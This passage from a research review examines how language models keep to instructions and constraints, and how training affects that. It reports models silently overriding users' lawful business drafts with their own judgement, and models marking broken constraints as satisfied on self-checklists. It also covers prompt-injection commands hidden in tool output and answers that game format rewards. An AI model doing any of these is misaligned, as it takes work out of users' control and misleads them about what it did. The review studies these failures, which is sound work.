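Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored each proposal from 0 to 4 on how well it followed its constraints. The first two columns of figures give the share of proposals that scored below 4 even though the model that wrote them could restate the rules. The last column compares the average score after six turns of pressure with the score when the model wrote a proposal in one go.

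| Model | Judged by Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 | Change in score under pressure (Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | −0.17 |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | −0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | −0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | −0.70 |

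The stronger model did better in both the GPT and Gemini pairs, whichever judge scored them. With Opus 4.6 as judge, the two GPT models differed by 6 proposals out of 76, which could easily be chance. With GPT-5.4 as judge, they differed by 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Flash-Lite by 39 proposals with one judge and 12 with the other.

Some of these failures had causes other than pressure. When Opus 4.6 judged each turn, 42.1% of Flash-Lite's first drafts already fell short. The share rose to 78.9% at the second turn and 86.8% by the fifth. GPT-5.4's average score was almost the same with and without pressure, so most of its failures would probably have happened without it.

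Opus 4.6 also rated most of the failures as minor, scoring 91.1% of them at 3, which means the proposal stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it. In a separate count of individual constraints, Llama failed 15.2%, although 93.4% of its proposals had at least one problem. Hard and soft accuracy differ in the same way.

Kruthof leaves open whether sycophancy caused the failures. The models may have treated each new request as a revision of the brief, or been trying to make the proposal more impressive. Kruthof counts the large differences between models as evidence against sycophancy, arguing that it should affect all of them equally. But models can differ in how sycophantic they are, so the differences don't rule it out.

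Reminders helped only some of the models. When Kruthof had the models go back over the brief after the second and fourth turns, Qwen3's failure rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0%, but Llama's hardly changed, at 92.1% compared with 93.4%. Fu and colleagues' reminders may have worked better because they came just before the answer, whereas Kruthof's simulated user kept asking for improvements after each reminder.

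### How the judge affects the ranking

As a judge, GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals an average of 0.535 points lower than Opus 4.6 did. This raised the failure rates a great deal, because only the top score of 4 counts as compliance and 84.5% of the scores under pressure were 3 or 4.

The judges agreed much more closely on the effect of pressure. The average score fell from 3.77 to 3.45 with Opus 4.6 as judge and from 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4, both about a third of a point. So a study with one judge can measure a change in compliance fairly well even if its absolute rates mean little.

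The rankings are most reliable where the two judges, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, agree. Both ranked GPT-5.4 first, GPT-5.4-mini second and Gemini 3.1 Pro third. Self-preference can't explain GPT-5.4's lead, since Opus 4.6 also ranked it first. The bottom of the ranking is uncertain. Opus 4.6 ranked Llama last, while GPT-5.4 ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 last but scored the bottom four models within three percentage points of one another.

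Using different judges for different models can distort a ranking further. Kruthof originally had GPT-5.4 judge Sonnet and Opus 4.6 judge the other models, so that no judge scored a model from its own family. This gave Sonnet a failure rate of 98.7%, the worst of the seven. When Opus 4.6 judges all the models, Sonnet's rate is 75.0%, slightly lower than Flash-Lite's and much lower than Llama's. Sonnet's true rank is unclear, because Opus 4.6 may be too lenient on another Claude model or GPT-5.4 may be too strict on Sonnet. The two judges disagreed more about Sonnet than about any other model.

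Human raters were stricter than a judge model that checked the constraints one by one. The raters, who did not know which model had written each proposal, marked 61 of 486 constraints as stretched or broken, while the judge marked 26. They considered 27 of the 61 outright violations, and the judge found none. By the human labels, 7.7% of proposals had an outright violation without pressure, and 36.6% did with it.

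### Commands that arrive later

A constraint may also conflict with a later command from someone other than the user. The inverse scaling contest included a simple test of this, the Prompt Injection task, in which the model had to copy or capitalise sentences with commands hidden in them.

Performance on it rose and then fell with scale. Two abilities that both grow with size, copying the text and carrying out the command, can produce this inverted U. If they are independent,

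success = chance of copying correctly × (1 − chance of obeying the command).

The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Model | Copies correctly | Obeys the command | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Medium | 96% | 10% | 86% |
| Large | 99% | 60% | 40% |

From the small model to the medium one, the improvement in copying outweighs the greater tendency to obey. Beyond the medium model, copying has almost no room to improve, so the tendency to obey determines the result.

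Little in the contest models' training or prompts indicated which instruction should take priority. Most of the models had no post-training, and each prompt was a single block of text in which the command came after the rule. Developers now usually separate a conversation into system messages from the developer, messages from the user and output from tools such as web search. They also train models to give priority to the developer, then the user, then the tools.

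### Ranking developers, users and tools

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, tested whether current models follow this order. All three work for HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI and has a commercial interest in the weaknesses such tests reveal. Their benchmark has 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions. In some, the user asks for something the developer has forbidden. In the others, a tool returns useful information with an inserted command that the model should ignore.

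Programs check most of the responses, and GPT-5.6 Terra judges the rest. Its pass or fail decisions matched human labels on all 300 responses in a check. On average, the models passed at least 96% of the test scenarios that had no conflict, so they rarely failed because the tasks were too hard.

The table shows how often ten of the 32 tested configurations put the higher-ranking instruction first. The last two columns show the effect of warning the model in its system message about commands hidden in tool output.

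| Model | Developer against user | User against tool, overall | User against tool, no warning | User against tool, detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 84.2% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 80.4% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8% | 89.3% | 81.4% | 95.7% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% | 61.4% | 83.4% |
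| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 56.0% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

The best current assistants do not show the decline seen in the contest's larger models. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the inserted commands every time, and GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 on both kinds of conflict.

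Size is a poor guide when the models come from different developers. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, beat Qwen3, which has more than seven times as many, by 35 points on conflicts between developer and user and by 88 points on conflicts between user and tool. Gemma is also the newer model and ran with reasoning on, so this isn't evidence that smaller models are easier to control. Differences in training are the most likely explanation. The same Qwen3 model also did very badly at sticking to fixed-output instructions in Camassa and Shiller's tests.

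The warnings help to show whether a model is unable to resist inserted commands or just does not resist them by default. Grok 4.20 resisted only 31.0% of the commands without a warning and 88.9% with a detailed one, so it could resist most of them but needed a warning. Qwen3 did not improve with warnings. By this report's definition, Grok was much more controllable than Qwen3 in this respect, although both did badly without a warning.

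Adding more detail to a developer's rule did not always help. On a set of direct requests to break the rule, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system message told the model to ignore attempts to override it. When the message also gave the exact words of a refusal, average compliance fell to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. The scoring was stricter for this version because a model had to use the prescribed refusal as well as keep the rule, so some of the models that failed may still have refused in their own words.

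Style was the easiest thing for text from a tool to change. Models resisted 80.3% of attempts to make them disclose information but only 49.8% of attempts to change the format or wording of the answer. Commands to answer in a different language succeeded more than half the time. Models may resist these commands less because changing the language looks harmless, while leaking private data looks suspicious. That would be reasonable up to a point, but the answer is still not in the language the user asked for.

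High scores on conflicts between developer and user instructions also mean that the user has less control. If a developer bans a topic and the user asks about it, the model can't satisfy both. A claim that one model is more controllable than another therefore has to specify who controls it.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Control Illusion* that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus had more influence on which instruction a model followed than whether the instruction was in the system or user message. They suggest that models learn this deference from the social relationships described in their pretraining text. If so, a request that seems to come from an expert may override a developer's rule, even though the expert has no official role in the conversation.

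### When the user withdraws the rule

It is less clear what a model should do when the person who set a rule later asks to drop it. *The lighthouse* (EshAlora, 2026) tested this on 19 models in a 30-turn story about a lighthouse. In the first message, the user required every reply to end with a fixed line, without exception, and said that any later request to drop the rule would be part of the story. In the 28th message, the user stepped out of the story, said the test was over and asked the model to drop the line.

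Thirteen models refused, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which quoted the user's original rule as its reason. The much stronger Claude Opus 5 gave in. In two model families, only the most expensive model gave in.

This is a hobbyist's test with about one run per model, and the pattern could easily be chance. If one model in a family of three gives way at random, it will be the most expensive one a third of the time, and this would happen in two such families about one time in nine.

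Opus 5's response may not have been a mistake either. People change their minds, and the 28th message looked like a sincere request from someone who had finished playing. But the user had foreseen this request and said to ignore it. A program that checks for the closing line will count Haiku as compliant and Opus 5 as non-compliant, but it can't show which model understood the user better.

### Changing the work without saying so

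A model may also depart from an instruction because it judges that something else would be better. If it doesn't mention the change, the user may never notice.

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting negotiated payment terms, writing a staff policy or updating a company's internal software interface. The model was supposed to write what the user asked for, or keep any suggested changes clearly separate from the main draft. Any unflagged change to the instructions counted as a silent override.

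| Model | Silent overrides | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 of 145 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 of 145 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 20 of 145 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 of 145 | 12.4% |
| The other 11 models together | 71 of 1,595 | 4.5% |

The 13 non-Claude models had a combined rate of 5.8%. The difference from the two Claude models is far too large to be chance, so the main doubts are about how the study counted and judged the responses.

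The headline rates count missing responses from the Claude models as non-overrides, so they probably understate the override rates of both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, especially Fable 5.2. Counting only complete responses, the rates rise to 46.3% for Opus 5.5 and 35.8% for Fable 5.2, which implies that 11 responses were missing for Opus 5.5 and 25 for Fable 5.2.

The treatment of missing responses also affects the comparison between the two Claude models. On the headline figures, the models differ by 13.1 points (z ≈ 2.3, p ≈ 0.02). With only complete responses, the difference falls to 10.4 points (z ≈ 1.7, p ≈ 0.09). The order of the two models is therefore uncertain on these figures. The tests are unpaired, although both models received the same prompts.

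Capability alone doesn't explain the overrides well. Fable 5.2 is the stronger Claude model, yet it seems to have overridden instructions less often than Opus 5.5, or at least not clearly more often. GPT-6.2 Sol is also an advanced recent model, and its rate was less than a third of Opus 5.5's. If capability were the main cause, models at a similar level should behave more alike. The two outliers are both from Anthropic, which suggests a cause in its training.

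Capability may still contribute. Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol had about three times the average rate of the remaining 11 models. A model has to detect a possible problem with a payment term before it can soften the term in response, so some weak models may follow such instructions only because they detect no problem.

AlShikh is a co-founder of Writer, which sells its own AI models to businesses and competes with Anthropic for the kind of customer that the prompts represent. This potential competing interest makes an independent replication more valuable, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

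Deciding what counts as an override also takes judgement. A longer payment deadline clearly weakens the user's terms, but people may disagree about a sentence that makes a staff policy sound less harsh. A judge that treats Claude's usual caveats as changes of substance will inflate the Claude models' override rates. Kruthof's two judges disagreed most about a Claude model, so human labels and scores from more than one judge would be especially useful here.

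The overrides were most common in sensitive fields. The two Claude models together overrode 70.8% of legal requests, 66.7% of those on difficult staff matters, and 65.4% in both healthcare and finance. If the study's 145 requests were spread evenly over its 12 business areas, each of these figures would come from about 24 responses, and the Claude rate in the other eight areas would be about 20%, still well above the other models' average. The other models' highest reported rate, 19.9%, was also on legal requests. Caution about legal and medical risks could explain this pattern.

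AlShikh also challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides, over four turns each. Claude admitted to substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of these cases, and deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats in another 20.0%. The admissions are weak evidence about why the overrides happened, because a sycophantic model may agree with an accusation whether or not it is true. Making the same accusation about drafts that had followed the instructions would show how often Claude admits to changes it never made.

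Users have made similar complaints outside formal tests. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude models of trying to sabotage machine-learning research at every stage. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when people use its models. But it had deliberately limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, such as its work on kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips. Users may find it hard to tell whether a model has overridden their instructions or its developer has limited the skill they need.

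Older models also make silent changes. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes cases in which the prompt explicitly told GPT-4o to report only what a document stated, but the model stated the exact opposite with no disclaimer or correction. In other cases, it reported the claim but added doubts, which at least signalled disagreement to the reader. The paper's title attributes this behaviour to alignment training, although a strong prior about the facts could also lead a model to reverse an unfamiliar claim.

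### Raising a concern openly

A model may be right that a request has a problem, so training it to ignore every problem it identifies would also make some results worse. Flagging the problem openly preserves most of the benefit and leaves the decision to the user. Suppose a model identifies a term as too harsh in ten contracts and is right about eight of them. If it silently softens the term in all ten, the user gets two bad contracts and doesn't know that anything has changed. If it drafts all ten as instructed and adds a note to each suggesting the change, the user can accept eight of the suggestions and reject two.

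*The Pushback Paradox* (2026) objects that a model which pushes back on instructions can no longer be corrected and so can't be stopped. This is a serious worry about models that act on their disagreement. But a model can state an objection and then do what the user asked, and the user then keeps control and learns about the problem. Even a refusal is easier to deal with than a silent override, because the user knows to look for another way to get the work done.

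Models often fail to mention problems that they can recognise. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models received instructions to adopt two incompatible personas. They acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether both could be satisfied, but in only 22% when carrying out a task. Another 36% of the task responses mentioned some tension without calling the instructions incompatible, and 42% mentioned no tension. The direct question may have helped by suggesting that there was a conflict.

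This gap varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap, acknowledged the conflict in nearly all the direct checks but rarely while answering. Gemini Flash-Lite was the most likely to mention it unprompted, so a model evidently doesn't have to be among the most capable to be relatively open about a conflict.

Asking a model to check its own work is not enough to reveal problems, and can falsely reassure the user. In DriftBench, models had to include a checklist of the constraints with the final proposal. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which a commercial model had stretched or broken a constraint. The constraint appeared on the model's checklist in up to 229 of them. The model marked it as satisfied in 223 and never flagged a problem. It openly proposed changing the constraint in only two of the 282 cases.

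Flagging a concern openly can break a constraint. If the instruction is to return only JSON, or exactly fifty words, an added note will make the response fail. A benchmark such as IFEval would then score a model that adds a warning below one that doesn't. Developers can avoid this by providing a separate place for warnings, such as an extra field in the JSON, so that the draft can follow the instructions exactly and the user still sees the warning.

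## Whether training can keep compliance in step with capability

Many differences in how well models comply come from post-training. Whether more capable models stay easy to instruct therefore depends partly on whether developers can train compliance as effectively as they train other abilities.

Developers can cheaply train models to keep following constraints as they become more capable, provided a program can check those constraints. Some of the improvement carries over to constraints the model never practised, but careless training makes its answers worse. Some researchers argue that larger or longer-trained models are harder to change with any further training. Their evidence comes mostly from small models, and later work suggests that developers can avoid part of the problem.

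### Rewarding constraints that a program can check

The standard method is reinforcement learning in which a program supplies the reward. The version that Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* works as follows:

1. Take an ordinary request from a public set of training prompts and add up to five or six constraints, such as a word limit and a required keyword. A list of known conflicts prevents contradictory combinations.
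2. Have the model write 16 answers.
3. Run a short program for each constraint, and reward each answer for the constraints it meets.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with new prompts.

Pyatkin and colleagues used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts in most experiments. A typical run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

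Suppose a prompt has one constraint, worth a reward of 1, and four of the 16 answers meet it. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing answer is 0.75 above average and each failing one is 0.25 below. If all 16 answers fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The method therefore strengthens behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. A model that complies 5% of the time has a 56% chance of producing at least one passing answer in 16 attempts.

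Models seem to have this kind of unused ability. *VerIF* (2025) reports that when two models got 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt, the share of prompts with at least one compliant answer was over 20% higher than with a single attempt.

Training on pairs of good and bad answers worked less well than reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two methods on the same prompts, starting from Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 89.7%, while training on pairs lowered it to 79.7%. Each pair needed a fully compliant answer from one of five existing models, and the best of these met every constraint in only 26% of prompts. Many of the hardest prompts therefore probably produced no pair.

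### How far the gains carry over

A model could do well on IFEval just by being trained on the types of constraint it contains. To test for this, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote IFBench, which has 300 prompts with new types of constraint, such as using two statements for every question. When they published it in 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, although many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval.

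The training used the IFEval constraints and another 29 constraint types, called IFTrain, that do not appear in IFBench. The table gives the percentage scores of three assistant models before and after training.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
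| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The gains on IFBench are much too large to be chance, and they are larger in points than the gains on IFEval, but IFBench left more room to improve. For Tülu 3, training eliminated 59% of the failures on IFEval and 26% of those on IFBench. The 26% figure may still overstate how well the training generalises, because the researchers designed IFTrain to teach skills such as copying and counting, which IFBench also tests.

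Varied training helped models follow constraints. Models trained on several constraints at once did better, even on benchmarks with no more than two or three per prompt. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on limits of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked at least as well as training on the tested range alone.

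### When the constraint crowds out the task

The training made ordinary answers worse. Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its score on school mathematics fell by only 1.1 points. One prompt asked how a flower shop should price its plants and required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem.

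Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts without showing it the constraints. It gave higher ratings to the answers from before the training. Some of this loss in quality is unavoidable, since a summary whose words must begin with successive letters of the alphabet will be a worse summary. The AlpacaEval result is better evidence of harm because its prompts lack those added constraints.

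To reduce the harm, the researchers added a reward model that estimates how much people would like an answer. With V as the reward for meeting constraints, the total reward is

- V + 1 if the answer meets a constraint and the reward model rates it above a threshold
- V − 0.5 if it meets a constraint but the rating is at or below the threshold
- V if it meets none.

With the new reward, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the model scored only 86.1% on IFEval and 30% on IFBench, down from 44.6%. It kept less than half of the IFEval gain and about a quarter of the IFBench gain. Pyatkin and colleagues call the loss of compliance slight, which is hard to reconcile with the IFBench scores. The two runs also differed in other settings, so the new reward may not explain the whole drop.

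The formula still favours compliance over usefulness. With a single constraint worth 1, a poor answer that meets it scores 0.5, while an excellent answer that breaks it scores 0.

### Including the task in the reward

Goldstein and colleagues instead included the task in the score. Their training set, LIFT-Train, uses the same kinds of task and the same scoring as LIFT-Bench, so a large part of the reward depends on covering what the prompt asked for. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 180 steps on either LIFT-Train or IFTrain. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

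| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| LIFT-Bench | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| ComplexBench | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

Each kind of training produced large gains only on tests that resemble it. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench resemble neither training set, and no score on them changed by more than two points. Changes this small could be sampling error, though Goldstein and colleagues treat them as evidence that LIFT-Train generalises better.

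Training on LIFT-Train kept answers more useful than training on IFTrain did. By step 390, 38% of the IFTrain model's answers earned a high reward with fewer than 30 words, and none of the LIFT-Train model's did. The IFTrain model answered one counting problem with a long list of numbers inside nested quotation marks, which met the constraint and earned full marks. The two training sets cover different topics and formats, but a version of LIFT-Train with prompts closer in form to IFTrain's also avoided the collapse in usefulness.

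The 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench may come partly from the model learning to write what the judge accepts, because the benchmark and the training reward use the same judge. That judge accepted 221 of the 227 passages that people had labelled good, but also 45 of the 78 they had labelled bad.

### Voice and restraint are harder to score

A program can't check whether an answer sounds like a particular author, so the reward for voice has to come from people or another model.

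Errors in such a reward weaken the training signal. In the LIFT check, a good passage had a 97% chance of passing and a bad one 58%. A good passage would therefore earn only about 0.4 more reward on average than a bad one, compared with 1 more under a perfect checker. Training can still work with that difference, but if the judge consistently misses a particular fault, the model may learn to produce it.

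In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) needed neither human labels nor a stronger model to obtain rewards for constraints such as playing a role or imitating an author's style. They had a model answer a request with and without a given constraint, then trained a small reward model to tell the two answers apart. This method assumes that the answer written with the constraint meets it, so if the model imitates an author poorly, the reward model may learn to reward poor imitations.

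The reward model was fast but only moderately accurate. On 50 sets of answers that people had ranked, its rankings correlated with theirs at 0.61, compared with 0.73 for QwQ-32B used as a judge. It took 0.3 seconds per set, while QwQ-32B took 35.7.

Combining this reward with program checks raised the IFEval score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model from 61.7% to 71.7%. On ComplexBench, which tests constraints unlike those used in training, the score rose from 55.2 to 60.7. The average over six reasoning and knowledge tests stayed at 52.0, though the scores on two competition mathematics tests fell by 1.3 and 2.7 points. The training also included mathematics and science problems, which probably helped preserve those skills.

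These results come from mixed benchmarks, so they do not show how well the model learned to imitate a voice, and better formatting could account for some of the gain. Restraint is harder still to reward because a model can show too much of it. A tutor that never reveals an answer will pass every test for giving too much away, even if it refuses to explain the method. Training therefore needs examples of both too little restraint and too much.

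### Training on conflicting instructions

Developers can use automated checks to teach a model whose instructions come first, as well as how to format an answer. In most training examples that teach this priority, at least one of the conflicting instructions is a constraint. For example, the system message might forbid bullet points while the user asks for them. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) added conflicts between two whole tasks.

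In one of their examples, the system message says to put the user's message inside XML tags (labels that mark where text begins and ends), and the user's message says to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. The correct response puts the user's instruction inside the tags without carrying it out. Because each task is a simple operation on text, a program can produce both the right response and the wrong one. The researchers made 9,544 such pairs and trained two models to prefer the right responses.

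The score is a model's performance on a task with a conflict, as a share of its performance on the same task without one. A model that succeeds 90% of the time without a conflict and 63% with one would score 70%. After training, the average score on four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. The gains extended to tool use and other languages, although the training examples were all artificial exercises in English.

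Adding the new pairs to 6,306 existing examples also improved results, by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma compared with the existing examples alone. The combined set was two and a half times as large, so some of this gain may come from the extra data rather than the new type of conflict.

Training on the new pairs alone had little effect on tasks without conflicts. Average performance rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma. In a few cases the models did better with a conflict than without one, which Chen and colleagues regard as a sign of excessive defensiveness. They did not test attacks designed to defeat the trained models.

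### Revising the answer afterwards

A developer who can't retrain a model can have it revise its answers. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) call this Instruction Boosting in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*. They tested it on five open models, using 538 requests with two to ten constraints each.

In the best practical method, the model rewrote its draft five times and a judge model picked the most compliant version. With two constraints, this raised the share of constraints met by at most 7 percentage points, for Mixtral 8x22B. With ten, the largest gain was 4 points, for Llama 3.3 70B, which rose from 66% to 70%. If the constraints were independent, that gain would raise Llama's chance of meeting all ten from about 1.6% to 2.8%.

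The judge was correct only 73% of the time, which limited the gains. When a program chose among Llama's rewrites instead, the model met about 75% of the ten constraints, so Llama had often produced better rewrites that the judge did not choose. Rewriting a draft also worked better than choosing among five fresh answers. According to another judge, at most seven more answers out of 538 failed to address the request after revision.

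Elder and colleagues argue that long lists of constraints are difficult partly because some pairs are hard to satisfy together, such as writing 300 words without repeating any. Their average conflict score rises from 0.24 with two constraints to 2.03 with ten. But the score is the sum of failures over every pair divided by the number of constraints, so it would grow ninefold, to 2.16, even if every pair were equally difficult. The larger number of pairs can therefore explain the increase, which is not evidence that the typical pair is harder in longer lists.

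### Do larger models resist training?

All of these methods except revision change the model. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that pretraining makes such changes fragile, and more fragile in larger models.

They treat a language model as a way of compressing its training text. When new data disturbs the model, their theory predicts that its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

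change in fit ∝ 1 ÷ size of dataset.

If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the post-training data, the model's fit to the post-training data should worsen 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further. Their derivation assumes that the model fits all the datasets at the same time, but developers train on them one after another.

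One of their experiments tested whether a model is easier to move back towards its earlier behaviour than forwards. They saved Llama models at three points during instruction tuning and trained each version on the others' answers. Training on an earlier version's answers gave a lower error in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 versus 0.1721. The two directions also used different text, so the earlier versions' answers may just have been easier to predict.

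A second experiment tested how quickly models lose what they have learned. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more positive or safe examples lost that behaviour faster at first. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones also lost it faster at first, then more slowly. TinyLlama showed the same pattern as its pretraining grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

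Ji and colleagues interpret the fast initial drop as a return to pretrained behaviour. Alternatively, a larger model might learn more from each example, including the examples of negative reviews or unsafe answers. If so, it should be easier to train for compliance. Ji and colleagues leave open how the effect changes with size, and results from three models of up to 7 billion parameters can't establish the behaviour of much larger ones.

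*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts this account and argues that the training examples that differ most from what the model would have predicted cause the most reversion. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) challenge the account in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explaining reversals by the model's current behaviour and the variety of its answers.

In the simplest version of their theory, let p be the probability that the model behaves as trained. Let N₁ measure how narrow its range of desired answers is, and N₂ how narrow its range of undesired ones is. Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities, so it is 1 for a single possible answer and 0.25 for four equally likely ones. The pull back is then proportional to

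p × N₁ − (1 − p) × N₂.

If p is 0.9 and both ranges contain four equally likely answers, the formula gives 0.2. If the model has only one desired answer, the result rises to 0.875. More varied training should therefore make compliance last longer. The formula also applies in both directions, so bad behaviour can be as reversible as good behaviour. We would not expect this if models simply returned to their pretrained behaviour.

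Huang and colleagues also found, in tests on safety and sentiment, that models relearned a lost behaviour faster than they had first learned it. The earlier training still had some effect after the behaviour had weakened. If a new round of training damages compliance, a developer may therefore be able to restore it with fairly little further training.

### Longer pretraining

More pretraining can also make a model worse after instruction tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. Before tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on several standard tests.

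In experiments on models with 15 to 90 million parameters, pretrained on 4 to 128 billion tokens, a given change to the parameters did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained. Eventually this damage outweighed the benefit of further pretraining. Smaller changes did less damage but could leave the model worse at its new task.

The effect did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models had at most about 430 training tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the 1-billion-parameter model. If the effect depends on this ratio, the risk comes from training a small model on very many tokens, and making the model larger would reduce it.

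How developers pretrain a model also matters. They usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, towards the end of pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this reduction makes models more sensitive to later changes. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the damage from tuning jumped when the learning rate began to fall. This evidence is correlational, and most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

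Experiments that change pretraining give more direct support. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters at a constant learning rate. These models did better after tuning than models pretrained with the usual learning rate decay, even where they had been worse beforehand. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a similar benefit in models with 1 billion parameters from weight decay, which keeps parameters small. Difficulty in tuning therefore results at least partly from choices that developers can change.

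These studies measured how models respond to further training, not whether larger models ignore more of the constraints in a prompt. A model that is fragile under fine-tuning could still follow a word limit perfectly.

### Three forecasts

Researchers' results suggest three different expectations for more capable models. They make different predictions, although more than one could be partly right.

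| Forecast | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and obedience trade off | Training that improves one harms the other, whatever the model's size | Large gains in one with no loss in the other |
| Scale repairs the dip | Larger models recover with the same post-training, even on constraints that nobody trained for | Failures that persist in larger models until developers train against them |
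| Compliance follows measurement | Models improve quickly on constraints that developers test and reward, and slowly on others | Large gains on constraints unlike any in training |

A trade-off between compliance and capability is probably avoidable. Ren and colleagues improved compliance without lowering average performance on other tests. Some methods do lower performance. Kwon and colleagues' training on compliant reasoning traces, for example, reduced accuracy. But the size of the drop varies so much between methods that it probably depends mainly on the training.

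The U-shaped results on PaLM and the steep improvement among Qwen3.5 models support the idea that scale can reverse a dip. But scale does not prevent bad post-training from reducing compliance. GLM-5.3 complied worse than GLM-5.2 on whole-document constraints even though the base model was the same, so a bigger model could get worse in the same way.

The LIFT experiment fits the third forecast best, since each kind of training mostly improved scores on the tests that resembled it. IFBench scores are also consistent with that forecast. Leading models scored below 50% when the benchmark appeared, and the best now score above 80%. General progress could also explain this rise, because models were improving in other ways when the test became public.

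Training can sometimes generalise much further. Chen and colleagues' artificial exercises improved performance on realistic conflicts, perhaps because both require the model to treat a lower-ranking instruction as text to process. Imitating different authors' voices may not depend on a shared skill in this way, so learning to write like one author may not help much with another.

A good test would apply the same post-training to models of several sizes and score them on private constraints, with people judging voice and restraint. If the larger models improved equally on trained and untrained constraints, much of the improvement would come from scale. If they improved only on the trained ones, developers would have to find ways to reward compliance with the rest.
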